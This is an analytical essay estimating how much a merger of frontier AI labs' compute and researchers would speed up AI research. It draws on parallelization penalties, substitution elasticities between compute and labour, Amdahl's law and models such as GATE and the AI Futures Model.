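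Forethought's β of 0.25 can't be compared directly with GATE's 0.32 because the two aren't in the same units. Forethought measures software by how much useful AI labour a lab can get from its compute, and assumes this has been doubling every three months. It puts the doubling time of training efficiency, which is closer to what GATE measures, at six months. On that scale, Forethought's β would be about 0.5.

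We can't set λ aside in this way for the merger question, because a merger raises research effort suddenly and the immediate effect depends on λ alone.

### What past progress can tell us

The best historical data are about the ratio of λ to β. If research effort grows at a steady rate for a long time, software efficiency settles into steady growth as well. For the growth rate to stay constant, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as S^β. Then

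growth rate of S = (λ / β) × growth rate of R

This kind of data can only tell us the ratio of the two exponents, λ/β, not the value of either one. Epoch AI takes a ratio of about 1.25 for software from the work of Erdil and colleagues. A λ of 0.4 with a β of 0.32 gives that ratio, and so does a λ of 0.7 with a β of 0.56. Both pairs describe the past equally well, but for m = 2.5 the first gives a speedup of 1.4 and the second gives 1.9.

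To separate them, we would need to see what happens when research effort changes suddenly. OpenAI's growth in 2025 comes fairly close, since its compute rose by as much in one year as it would in the larger merger. But its AI agents also improved that year and the remaining ideas presumably got harder, so λ would be hard to isolate even with access to OpenAI's records.

Stockfish has the advantage of being a single software project with a clear measure of success. Epoch AI says Stockfish had by far the best data of the available cases, but that Epoch anchors only "weakly" to the result. Developing a chess engine doesn't require anything like a frontier lab's experiments, and GATE uses the same 0.4 for hardware research, which is different again.

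A larger body of evidence from economics points to a lower exponent. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined published estimates of the exponent in a meta-regression, a statistical method for finding the average result of many studies and what makes their results differ. The average was about 0.2. If that applied to a merger, multiples of 2.5 and 4.5 would speed up research by factors of only 1.2 and 1.4.

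The average hides a lot of variation, and Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias. They report higher values when studies:

- measure research input by labour,
- include variables for countries' international links,
- use population to represent the existing pool of knowledge, or
- use instrumental variables, a technique for separating cause from correlation.

Reported values are lower when studies measure research input by population or include only rich countries. The higher values for labour somewhat support using a figure above 0.2 when a merger brings in researchers as well as chips.

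Much of this research seems to compare countries, such as Jakob Madsen's 2008 test of growth models on international data, which Sequeira and Neves cite. Such estimates probably don't carry over to one AI lab. Companies in the same country hide their work from each other, so they probably duplicate more of it than colleagues who can read each other's results. When a country expands its research workforce, it has to bring in less experienced people, whereas the merged project would get staff from other frontier labs. Both differences suggest that 0.2 is too low for a merger.

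But a lab works on a much narrower set of problems than a country does, so its researchers may duplicate more of each other's work. And some mergers would mostly add experiment compute, which isn't the same as adding researchers.

A thought experiment also counts against very low values of λ. If λ = 0.2, a thousand average researchers get as much done as one average researcher working at four times normal speed. It's hard to believe that one such person could keep up with a frontier lab. The equivalent speed is about 16 times normal if λ = 0.4, and about 126 times if λ = 0.7.

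The exponent for a merger could still be low, because the exponent may change with size. The last five hundred researchers might get in each other's way much more than the first ten. The thought experiment covers the whole range from one researcher to a thousand, but a merger covers only the last factor of 2.5 or 4.5, where the penalty could be harsher.

The most direct evidence on compute comes from researchers' own guesses. According to Forethought, the AI 2027 team asked AI researchers how much slower their progress would be with a tenth of their compute, and they guessed about 40%. This implies that the speed of research is proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.22. If the same relationship holds for increases, and only compute grows, research would be 1.2 times as fast with 2.5 times the compute and 1.4 times as fast with 4.5 times the compute.

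In Forethought's equation, an exponent of 0.22 on compute means λ is about 0.44, close to the Stockfish figure. I think this agreement is weak evidence, because it assumes that compute has a weight of one half and that the penalty applies to compute at all.

AI 2027 says that a cluster with 5% of the former compute would do research about 5% as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the guesses. With an exponent of 0.22, research would go about half as fast as before.

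On this evidence, a λ of around 0.4 to 0.7 seems reasonable for a merger that adds staff as well as chips, but other values are still possible.

### Different losses in one number

Even a well-measured λ might be the wrong number for a merger, because it combines several losses that a merger would affect differently. Teams repeat each other's work, people spend time coordinating, and some steps have to wait for the results of others. A merger could reduce the repeated work, because one management can see what everyone is doing, but it would do little to reduce the waiting. It would probably make coordination harder, at least at first, because staff from rival companies would have to learn each other's code and habits.

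The merger's effect on repeated work and coordination could matter a good deal. With λ = 0.7 and m = 4.5, the project has 4.5 times the research effort but goes only 2.9 times as fast, a loss of 1.6 compared with a proportional speedup. If half of that loss is repeated work and the new management eliminates all of it, research goes 3.7 times as fast. If half of the loss is instead due to coordination and the merger doubles that half, research goes only about twice as fast.

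Economists who study mergers disagree about how duplicated research affects the results. Denicolò and Polo's *Duplicative Research, Mergers and Innovation* shows that a merger can increase innovation by preventing duplicated R&D, and that this is more likely when the firms' projects are highly correlated. The earlier model they respond to doesn't give this result because it considers only a merged firm that spreads its R&D budget evenly across its old research units. A national project that left every lab's teams in place, doing the same work as before, would miss much of the gain from avoiding duplication.

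The modellers reply, roughly, that a single exponent is good enough for their purposes. Epoch AI says that using total investment as the input keeps *GATE* simple, and that anyone who expects human bottlenecks can lower λ. Davidson and Houlden call their model a "glorified" back-of-the-envelope calculation. They defend their way of sampling its parameters by saying that uncertainty about the values matters much more than a more sophisticated procedure would.

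That answer is fair for a general forecast of AI progress, where research effort grows in roughly the usual way. It works less well for a merger, which reorganises research as well as enlarging it. Someone could choose a higher λ for a well-run merger and a lower one for a badly run one, but the exponent would then depend on their view of the merger, and historical estimates of λ would offer little guidance.

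## Whether compute can stand in for researchers

A government could take over data centres by law, but it couldn't easily force researchers to work for it. If many of the trailing labs' staff resigned, the merged project might have 2.5 times the leading lab's compute but hardly any more staff than that lab. Its research speed would then depend on how well the extra compute could make up for the missing researchers.

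Compute can stand in for researchers to some extent. A team with plenty of compute can try fifty settings of a new training method instead of working out which few are worth trying. But somebody still has to think of the method and notice when a result is wrong.

### The CES function

Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. Applied to AI research, it gives research effort as

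R = (w × C^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

where:

- C is experiment compute and L is research labour, each divided by what the leading lab had before the merger, so both start at 1.
- w is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which says how readily one input can replace the other.

If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and a lab can do well with a lot of one and little of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and more of one is of limited use without more of the other. If σ is 1, the formula becomes C^w × L^(1−w), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. Forethought's model uses this form with equal weights.

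This table shows research effort after a merger that adds compute but no staff, with equal weights:

| σ | m = 2.5 | m = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1.75× | 2.75× |
| 1 | 1.58× | 2.12× |
| 0.5 | 1.43× | 1.64× |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1× | 1× |

Even if compute and researchers are perfect substitutes, research effort rises by less than m, because half of the input hasn't grown. If they have to be used in fixed proportions, the extra chips sit idle, because every experiment needs a set amount of a researcher's time.

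A merger that includes the staff does much better. If compute and labour both grow 2.5-fold, research effort grows 2.5-fold for any value of σ, because the function has constant returns to scale. This figure leaves out any other penalty, and Trammell's point about repeated discoveries is a reason to expect one. A project that gets only some of the staff falls in between. With 4.5 times the compute, twice the researchers and σ = 1, research effort triples.

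When σ is below 1, adding compute alone can increase research effort only up to a limit. If σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal, it can at most double research effort.

### What manufacturing suggests about σ

The debate about σ is mostly about a different scenario, in which AI researchers become extremely numerous while compute stays fixed. Tom Davidson discusses this scenario in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion cite an estimate by Oberfield and Raval (2014) that σ is 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. For the wider economy, Davidson gives a range for ρ of −1.2 to −0.15, which corresponds to σ between about 0.45 and 0.87.

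In his scenario, with equal weights, the ceiling on research speed goes from about twice today's speed at one end of the range of values to 100 times at the other. The exact value matters far less for a merger that adds only compute. Over the same range, the speedup goes from 1.4 to 1.6 for m = 2.5, and from 1.6 to 2.0 for m = 4.5.

Davidson also objects that the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by only about a factor of two in studies, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. This objection is much weaker for a merger, because its factor of 2.5 is close to what economists have observed.

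His doubts about using manufacturing data at all still apply, because a lab can often learn something from a smaller experiment, while a factory can't easily replace a machine with a smaller one. He also notes that estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, and one explanation is that firms need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. If that is true of AI research, a project that added many chips but kept the same staff would gain little at first and more once it had reorganised.

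### Estimates from AI labs

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from the behaviour of four labs (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. It used 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year.

Their method assumes that labs choose the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research they want to do. When researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a lab should use more compute per researcher, and σ measures how much more. In their basic equation, a 1% rise in the ratio of wages to compute prices raises compute per employee by σ%, so they could estimate σ with a regression.

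They ran this in two versions, which gave opposite answers:

| Input alongside labour | Estimated σ | Standard error | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | strong substitutes |
| Number of near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.18 | close to perfect complements |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

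One version counts compute as the input, and the other counts experiments close to the size of the largest models. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and labs responded by using far more of it per employee, which suggests that compute can replace labour. But labs also trained much larger models, so each experiment close to that size became more expensive. Labs kept paying for these experiments even as their price rose faster than wages. If research needs experiments of that size, this suggests that labour couldn't replace them.

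For a merger, the compute version implies a speedup of about 1.7 for m = 2.5 and 2.5 for m = 4.5, with equal weights and no new staff. The frontier-experiments version is much less favourable. The number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run depends on its research compute divided by the compute in its largest training run. If the merged project has 2.5 times the research compute but also trains models with 2.5 times the compute, it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. To run more, it would have to limit the size of its models, and with σ near zero it would also need more staff to make use of the extra experiments.

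Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every lab in every year, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, which probably helps explain its high R² of 0.98.

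Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, which suggests a very different ratio. The size of the ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both results could be wrong. The staff numbers have a similar problem, because they don't separate researchers from sales or operations staff.

Whitfill and Wu report that their robustness checks gave qualitatively similar results, but the estimate for research compute is less stable than this suggests. With data from 2020 onwards, it falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. When they calculate compute prices differently, it falls to 0.89, which would make compute and labour mild complements. The estimate for frontier experiments is near or below zero in every check except the one that uses local wages to deal with confounding, where it is 0.13.

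They point out that if the compute version were correct, controlling for training compute shouldn't change its result, but adding that control changes the result completely. This counts against the compute version, though it doesn't show that the other version is right. If both are wrong, adding the control could make the estimate worse.

### Whether labs are already short of one input

The calculations with equal weights assume that a little more compute would help a lab about as much as a little more labour. A commenter on Davidson's post argued that such a balance today would be an astonishing coincidence. The commenter estimated that the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and the human labour at the frontier by only three or four.

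The weight matters a good deal for a merger that adds only compute:

| Weight on compute (w) | σ | m = 2.5 | m = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (short of researchers) | 0.5 | 1.1× | 1.2× |
| 0.2 (short of researchers) | 1 | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| 0.8 (short of compute) | 0.5 | 1.9× | 2.6× |
| 0.8 (short of compute) | 1 | 2.1× | 3.3× |

Changing the weight has a much larger effect here than changing σ. Even when the inputs are complements, a merger helps a lot if the leading lab has more ideas and staff than its chips can support, but it helps little if the lab already has more chips than its staff can use well.

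The commenter argues more broadly that compute and labour can't be strong complements. If they were, labour would now be the only constraint and extra chips would be nearly worthless, because compute has grown at least 10,000 times more than labour. Labs would also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, and they clearly haven't.

Davidson replied that labs aren't badly short of either input, because they pay very high salaries for top researchers and those researchers keep asking for more compute. But he found the larger point persuasive and concluded that ρ must be above −0.2 if the inputs are simply compute and labour. This puts σ above about 0.83. With equal weights, the merger's speedup is then at least 1.5 for m = 2.5 and 2.0 for m = 4.5.

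He thought the objection was weaker against the frontier-experiments version. Frontier models have grown along with the compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments hasn't grown by orders of magnitude and could still be a bottleneck. His own argument against that version was that the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

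Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* claims that the labs are limited by compute for experiments, not by researchers. But an older survey by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, found that AI researchers named talent more often than compute as the factor limiting their choice of projects. The survey covered academic and industry researchers generally, so Inference Magazine's claim is probably more relevant to a frontier lab today. That claim would put w above one half.

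The quality of the staff may matter as well as their number. Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as alike. But Davidson reports a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one rather than its median one. If that is roughly right, a merger that attracted a few dozen of the trailing labs' best people might gain more than you would expect from their number.

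### Experiment throughput in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which the group behind AI 2027 released in December 2025, combines compute and labour in more detail. It calculates experiment throughput, roughly the amount of useful experimentation a lab gets done, in these steps:

1. Add up human and AI coding labour on each kind of coding task, and combine the tasks with a CES function in which they substitute poorly for one another (ρ = −2, or σ = 1/3).
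2. Raise total coding labour to a power of about 0.5, a parallelization penalty.
3. Raise experiment compute to the power of 0.65, because extra compute also has diminishing returns.
4. Combine the two results with another CES function, with a median ρ of −0.155, or σ of about 0.87.

Research effort is then experiment throughput multiplied by research taste, which is how good the lab is at choosing experiments and learning from them. The lab's taste is the average of its researchers' taste, so hiring more people of the same quality doesn't improve it.

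In the last step, labour and compute are only slight complements. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, describes the group's assumption as similar to Cobb-Douglas. Diminishing returns to compute affect the result of a merger more than this complementarity does. With equal weights and no new staff, experiment throughput would be 1.3 times as high for m = 2.5 and 1.6 times for m = 4.5. Without the diminishing returns (the exponent of 0.65), it would be 1.6 and 2.0 times as high. If staff grew in proportion, throughput would be 1.6 to 1.8 times as high for m = 2.5 and 2.1 to 2.7 times for m = 4.5.

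The modellers polled AI researchers to estimate how strongly progress depends on experiment compute. The parameters are based on guesses about large changes, such as how much progress would slow with a tenth of the experiment compute or how fast it would be with unlimited coding labour.

People can draw quite different numbers from this kind of poll. Forethought's account of the AI 2027 team's earlier survey implies an exponent on compute of 0.22, but another reading of that survey gives 0.43. For m = 4.5, these exponents give speedups of 1.4 and 1.9.

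The modellers are very unsure about the extremes. Their 90% interval for how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times. They say only some of their parameters have an empirical basis and the rest are intuitive guesses. They also leave out the possibility that a lab with vast amounts of labour would move to research that needs less compute.

One reader doubted that a CES function holds at such extremes, because superhuman AI researchers might learn to get the same result from much smaller experiments. The modellers agreed with a related criticism that AI workers should ideally have a different parallelization penalty from human workers.

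These doubts matter less for a merger, at least while most of the labour is human. The researchers were guessing about tenfold changes in compute, so multiples of 2.5 and 4.5 are within the range they considered. However, we may not be able to learn much about gaining compute from guesses about losing it. A lab that loses 90% of its chips would presumably cancel its least useful experiments first, while a lab that gains chips has to find new experiments worth running.

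### Experiments that only a large pool allows

All of these models imply that each further unit of compute adds less than the one before. The best argument that a merger could speed up research more than they imply is that some advances show their benefits only at large scale. A lab testing them on small models would wrongly reject them, and pooled compute could support experiments too large for any single lab.

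Suppose the leading lab has 100 units of experiment compute a year, and a proper test of some new method takes 150. The lab can't run the test without taking compute from elsewhere. With m = 2.5, the project can run the test once and have 100 units left, and with m = 4.5 it can run three tests. If the important discoveries come from these tests, research could speed up by more than a factor of m.

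*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article in Epoch AI's newsletter, describes a study by Josephson's team at XLab, a research group at the University of Chicago. The team reviewed the published designs of successive language models, including the GPT, LLaMA and DeepSeek families, and sorted the algorithmic advances into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of compute.

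The benefit of multi-query attention depends on scale. It reduces the memory a model needs, but the researchers who introduced it in 2019 mostly tested it on models too small for memory to matter, and its value became clear only when models grew. Layer normalisation, by contrast, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, helped even the much smaller networks of 2016.

The team also ran tests on a language model with 165 million parameters, about a ninth the size of the full GPT-2. They measured how much extra compute the model would have needed to do equally well without each advance. Three advances that work at any scale were together equivalent to about 3.5 times the compute. From the literature, they estimate that advances that depend on scale can be equivalent to 10 to 50 times the compute or more, and that these account for perhaps 99% of the total gain from algorithms.

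If that is right, access to large-scale compute is a big advantage in research. But nearly all of the scale-dependent advances Josephson's team found were the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and some of its derivatives, so the evidence comes from close to a single case. Testing on a small model could show that some advances don't need scale, but it couldn't directly measure gains that appear only in large models. The study also leaves out the reinforcement learning and other training that labs do after the initial run, where experiments are often smaller and more numerous.

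DeepSeek shows that even labs with little compute can use advances that work best at scale. The most important innovations in DeepSeek-V3 were of this kind, yet its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with about 31 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's LLaMA 3.1.

Davidson argues that researchers can often extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson partly agrees, but replies that the experiments labs call small now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to show whether many scale-dependent ideas are promising. This supports the view that compute-rich labs have an edge over academics and small companies, but it is weaker evidence that a merger would help, because the leading lab already runs experiments of that size.

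Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which draws on interviews with AI researchers, leaves open how far many small experiments can replace large ones, though it notes that some new algorithms work only at large scale.

A merger would also increase scale only modestly. If its compute grows fourfold a year, the leading lab would have 4.5 times its present compute in about 13 months without a merger. A merger therefore lets researchers run the largest experiments earlier, which would be a major gain only if several important discoveries happened to require between one and 4.5 times the compute the leading lab can now use.

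### AI agents turn compute into labour

If AI agents can do research, a merger that adds only chips also adds labour, because the project can run more agents. Whitfill and Wu model this by adding the number of agents to the number of human researchers. They assume that after some date AI can fully replace a human researcher.

Suppose agents already do some share of the leading lab's research labour, and the merged project runs m times as many of them with the same human staff. With equal weights on compute and labour, research effort grows by these factors:

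| Share of labour done by agents before the merger | m = 2.5, σ = 1 | m = 2.5, σ = 0.5 | m = 4.5, σ = 1 | m = 4.5, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6× | 1.4× | 2.1× | 1.6× |
| Half | 2.1× | 2.1× | 3.5× | 3.4× |
| All | 2.5× | 2.5× | 4.5× | 4.5× |

When agents do half the work, σ barely matters, because labour grows nearly as fast as compute. Once agents do all the work, the project gets the full multiple, before any parallelization penalty, even if no human researchers join it.

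These numbers are too high if agents can do only some kinds of work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which research consists of many complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. Running 2.5 times as many agents gets more of the other tasks done, but the human tasks then limit overall progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise warns that compute for running AI becomes less valuable to research when it grows much faster than human labour.

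Researchers write code, but they also spend time thinking, designing experiments and talking to colleagues. METR explains that the value of extra code depends on how much code matters compared with these other activities, and on whether more of one makes the others more or less valuable. A project that could write 4.5 times as much code might still have to wait for the same few people to decide what to try.

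A lab can also run more agents without a merger. In June 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain could run two and a half times as many agents by moving another 9% of its compute to them. To scale up its experiments by the same factor, it would have to take much more compute from other uses.

As agents improve, experiment compute is likely to become the scarcer input at every lab. In the AI Futures Model, once coding labour is abundant, experiment throughput depends almost entirely on compute, with an exponent of 0.65. Pooling chips would then raise throughput 1.8-fold for m = 2.5 and 2.7-fold for m = 4.5 with no extra staff, compared with 1.3-fold and 1.6-fold if labour and compute have equal weight. A merger that combines only the labs' chips would therefore speed up research more once agents do most of the work than while human researchers still do it.

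## Research steps that cannot run in parallel

Pooled chips can run more experiments at once, but researchers still have to know what to test before they can run an experiment. Serial time is the time spent on research steps that have to wait for earlier ones, however much compute is available. If it makes up a large share of a lab's time, even a project with plenty of chips, staff and agents would speed up by much less than the factor by which its compute increased.

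### Where the waiting comes from

Training a model is a sequence of steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of examples and adjust the model's parameters, and the next step starts from the adjusted model. Extra chips can shorten a run by splitting each step between them, or by processing larger batches so that the run needs fewer steps.

Both methods have limits. When more chips share a step, each one has less to calculate, but they still have to exchange results, and eventually the exchange takes up most of the time. Larger batches also help less and less. A common approximation is

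steps needed = S × (1 + B\* / B)

where B is the batch size, S is the fewest steps that could ever be enough, and B\* is the critical batch size, at which the run needs twice that minimum. Suppose a lab already trains at B\*, and its batch grows in proportion to its chips, so that each step takes as long as before. With 2.5 times as many chips, the run goes 1.4 times as fast, and with 4.5 times as many it goes 1.6 times as fast. The run also uses 75% more compute in the first case and 175% more in the second. A run that starts well below B\* has more room to speed up.

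Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, adds another delay because some attempts take hours. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained teams of AI agents on attempts that lasted more than five hours. More chips allow more attempts at once, but they don't make any single attempt finish sooner. If each of 200 training steps had to wait for a five-hour attempt, the run would take six weeks. Labs can overlap the steps to some extent, but the model then learns partly from attempts by a slightly older version of itself.

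Researchers also wait between experiments. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes a typical month in which each team at a lab does one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to find bugs. Ideas that survive go on to larger tests and eventually into the main training run. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects a similar sequence when agents do the work. Fortune (2026) quotes him describing swarms of agents that tune small models and then move the best ideas to larger and larger ones.

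Berg and Ho think the time such trial runs take may partly explain why GPT-4.5, a large model OpenAI released in February 2025, took longer to train and needed much more human effort than expected.

A commenter on the forum post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* gives a more dramatic account, in which a run planned for a month or two took over a year. The commenter blames failed chips, network links and cables, which technicians have to find and repair. The comment refers to an OpenAI video but does not quote it, so the length of the delay is uncertain. If the account is roughly right, more chips would have helped with only part of the problem. OpenAI could have done several trial runs at once, but a larger cluster also has more parts that can fail.

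Trammell notes that experiments have "serial depth", because some of their calculations must wait for others. Faster chips would shorten the time each sequence of calculations takes. A merger adds chips without making them faster, so it only lets a lab run more sequences at once.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that the part of a calculation that can't run in parallel limits how much extra processors can speed up the whole. The usual formula is

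speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / m)

where s is the serial share, the fraction of the original time that goes to steps that extra compute can't shorten.

Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, of which three are serial. A project with m = 2.5 still needs those three days, but it cuts the other seven to 2.8, so the cycle takes 5.8 days and research goes 1.7 times as fast. With m = 4.5, the cycle takes about 4.6 days and research goes 2.2 times as fast. Even with unlimited compute, the cycle would take three days, which limits the speedup to 3.3 times.

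| Serial share (s) | m = 2.5 | m = 4.5 | Unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2× | 3.3× | 10× |
| 0.3 | 1.7× | 2.2× | 3.3× |
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 1.6× | 2× |
| 0.7 | 1.2× | 1.3× | 1.4× |

When s is high, a larger merger adds little speed. At s = 0.5, the project with m = 4.5 has 80% more compute than the one with m = 2.5 but is only about 15% faster.

There don't seem to be any public measurements of s for a frontier lab, but we can estimate it from a guess about compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider a company that gives its most valuable team all of its compute instead of the usual 20%. They guess that the team would go only about 1.5 times as fast, because it would still spend much of its time writing code while the chips sat idle. By Amdahl's formula, s would then be about 0.58, and the speedups for the two mergers would be 1.3 and 1.5.

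They also report two informal polls on how much faster people's research would go with ten times the compute. The polls are more relevant to a merger than guesses about losing compute, but their samples are weak. The median answer among 185 people on Twitter was between 1.2 and 2 times, towards the high end. Among six AI safety researchers it was 1.18 times. A twofold speedup, the top of the Twitter range, implies s = 0.44, and a speedup of 1.18 implies s = 0.83. For m = 4.5, these values of s give speedups of about 1.8 and 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland think frontier researchers' work depends more on compute than the respondents' work does, which would make s lower.

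People's answers may also reflect other limits, such as a shortage of ideas worth testing. The parallelization penalty, λ, similarly combines several limits, including some waiting, so applying both s and λ in full would count that waiting twice. For m = 2.5, values of s between 0.2 and 0.5 give about the same speedups as values of λ between 0.7 and 0.4.

### Whether the serial share is fixed

The main objection to using Amdahl's law here is that a lab can reorganise its research when it has more compute. A lab may try one setting after another only because it doesn't have enough compute to try them all at once. With more compute, it could run these steps in parallel.

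SkyPilot, which makes software for running AI workloads in the cloud, described a test of autoresearch. In this project by Karpathy, an AI agent repeatedly changes a small training program, runs a five-minute experiment and keeps the changes that help. With 16 GPUs, the agent tried six model widths at the same time and found the best of them in one round of experiments instead of six.

The same thing happens outside software. In *ENPIRE* (2026), several agents each controlled a robot, tested different ideas and copied one another's successful training recipes. Adding robots did not let any one robot do its task faster, but it greatly reduced the time it took to find a recipe that worked reliably.

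A project can also start steps early, for example by beginning a large test before the small one finishes and stopping the large test if the small one fails. This wastes some compute but shortens the wait. The leading lab can do this too, but a project with m = 4.5 would have enough compute to do it much more often.

How much time extra parallel trials save depends on how many a lab already runs. Suppose a team is searching for the best value of a setting, and each trial shows whether the best value is higher or lower than the one tried. One trial per round halves the remaining range, and four evenly spaced trials cut it to a fifth, so the search needs less than half as many rounds. But a team that already runs 100 trials per round cuts the range to 1/101 each time. With 250 trials per round it would finish only 1.2 times as fast, and with 450 only 1.3 times. The first few parallel trials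 save the most time per trial, and a frontier lab presumably made those savings long ago.

The project could instead do more ambitious experiments in the same time. John Gustafson made this reply to Amdahl in 1988, pointing out that people with bigger computers usually solve bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. If the project leaves its schedule unchanged and uses all of its compute in the parallel part, the amount of work it does rises by a factor of

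s + (1 − s) × m

With s = 0.3, this formula gives a speedup of 2.05 for m = 2.5 and 3.45 for m = 4.5, well above the 1.7 and 2.2 from Amdahl's law. But it measures the amount of work done, and the additional work may be less valuable than the original work, so a lab that runs 4.5 times as many experiments in a week may learn less than 4.5 times as much.

Some research has to be done in sequence because nobody can list the options in advance, so researchers must use earlier results to decide which few to look at. Trammell considers the extreme case of running every experiment at once. A model with ten trillion parameters, each with only two possible values, has 2 to the power of ten trillion possible settings. Storing them all with today's technology would require a device so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

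*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which asks how we could tell when a sprint project might succeed in building human-level AI, makes a similar distinction. Large-scale resources help more when researchers can try several approaches in parallel than when they have to solve known sub-problems in sequence. Slow feedback also limits how quickly the project can finish. On this view, s depends on the state of the field, and might fall when there are many promising ideas and rise when everyone is waiting for one result.

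AI agents could also change s. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that once AI can do all of a lab's coding quickly, giving the highest-priority team five times its usual compute would speed it up about five times, instead of 1.5 times. They reason that the next experiment could start almost as soon as the last one ended. That would mean a serial share near zero. But their estimate assumes that experiments finish five times sooner on five times the chips, which the limits on batch size and communication may prevent. It also seems to leave little time for people to think about the results.

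### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies the law to AI progress in general. According to the forecast behind the AI 2027 scenario, humans would need well over a century to get from current AI to superintelligence without AI's help and without more compute. The scenario fits nearly all of that progress into about a year, because AI is forecast to speed up research by a factor of 5, then 25, 250 and finally 2,000. The post argues that such speedups are possible only if AI accelerates almost every part of the research, including data collection, evaluations and the management of training runs.

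The AI 2027 forecasters had already answered a simpler version of this objection. They imagined an AI that is very good at choosing experiments but doesn't speed up carrying them out, which takes half of researchers' time. They argued that progress could still more than double because the experiments would be much better.

The post's author replied that this treats progress as the product of two factors, whereas AI research involves many activities, and excellence in one doesn't always make up for slowness in another. He also expected AI to get good at implementing experiments before it gets good at choosing them. In the comments he gave an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is much better than humans at 190 of them but gives little help with the other ten, at least 1% of the work stays at its old speed, so research can go at most 100 times as fast.

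A commenter named Ryan accepted the arithmetic but pointed out that it doesn't fit AI 2027's milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" matches the best human researchers at their whole job, works 30 times as fast and exists in 30 times as many copies. Even if the AI is no better than people at the ten difficult activities and extra copies don't help, it still does them 30 times as fast, which raises the limit on the speedup from 100 times to 3,000. Ryan concluded that any strong objection would have to be about compute, because experiments take time and chips however quickly the researchers think. He expected a somewhat slower takeoff than AI 2027 does.

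One of the forecasters agreed with Ryan, adding that their analysis already accounts for these bottlenecks, though they are very uncertain about it. The post's author then conceded that his argument depended mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. He still suspected that building an AI that good at everything researchers do would take longer than the forecast allows.

I think Ryan's reply answers the original argument, but it doesn't help the case for a merger. It relies on researchers thinking faster, which shortens a sequence of steps, while a merger adds researchers and chips that work at the same speed as before. If AI researchers do become much faster, waiting for experiments will probably take up a larger share of the remaining time, and extra chips can shorten each run only up to a point.

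The worry about activities that AI can't do has a more precise form in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In this model, research capacity can never exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1 / (1 − σ))

where L is human labour, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ, which is below 1, says how readily more of one task makes up for less of another. If AI can do 70% of the tasks and σ is close to zero, unlimited compute for AI raises research capacity to at most 3.3 times what the humans could do alone. This is the same as Amdahl's limit for s = 0.3. If σ is 0.5, the limit is about 11 times.

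The limit is proportional to L, so merging with the trailing labs raises it only if their staff join, not just their chips. For a multiple of 2.5 or 4.5, this matters only if the leading lab's agents have already brought the lab fairly close to the limit.

### How much research a lab can absorb

Trammell finds it implausible that enough researchers could double a technology's performance in ten minutes. The standard equations for research allow this because, although effort has diminishing returns, progress has no maximum speed. To make a robot factory more productive, engineers have to find, implement and test possible improvements, probably several times over, and hiring more engineers doesn't remove those rounds.

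He therefore proposes that effective research input is whichever is smaller:

- the raw input, such as researchers, agents and compute, or
- the capacity to divide up, coordinate and recombine their work, which he calls parallelization technology.

Suppose the leading lab's raw input is 1 and its capacity is 3. A merger with m = 2.5 raises effective input 2.5-fold, but one with m = 4.5 raises it only threefold until the project increases its capacity. If the lab's capacity is 1, even the larger merger adds nothing at first. The gain stops abruptly at the capacity limit, unlike in Amdahl's law, where each further chip helps a little less than the last.

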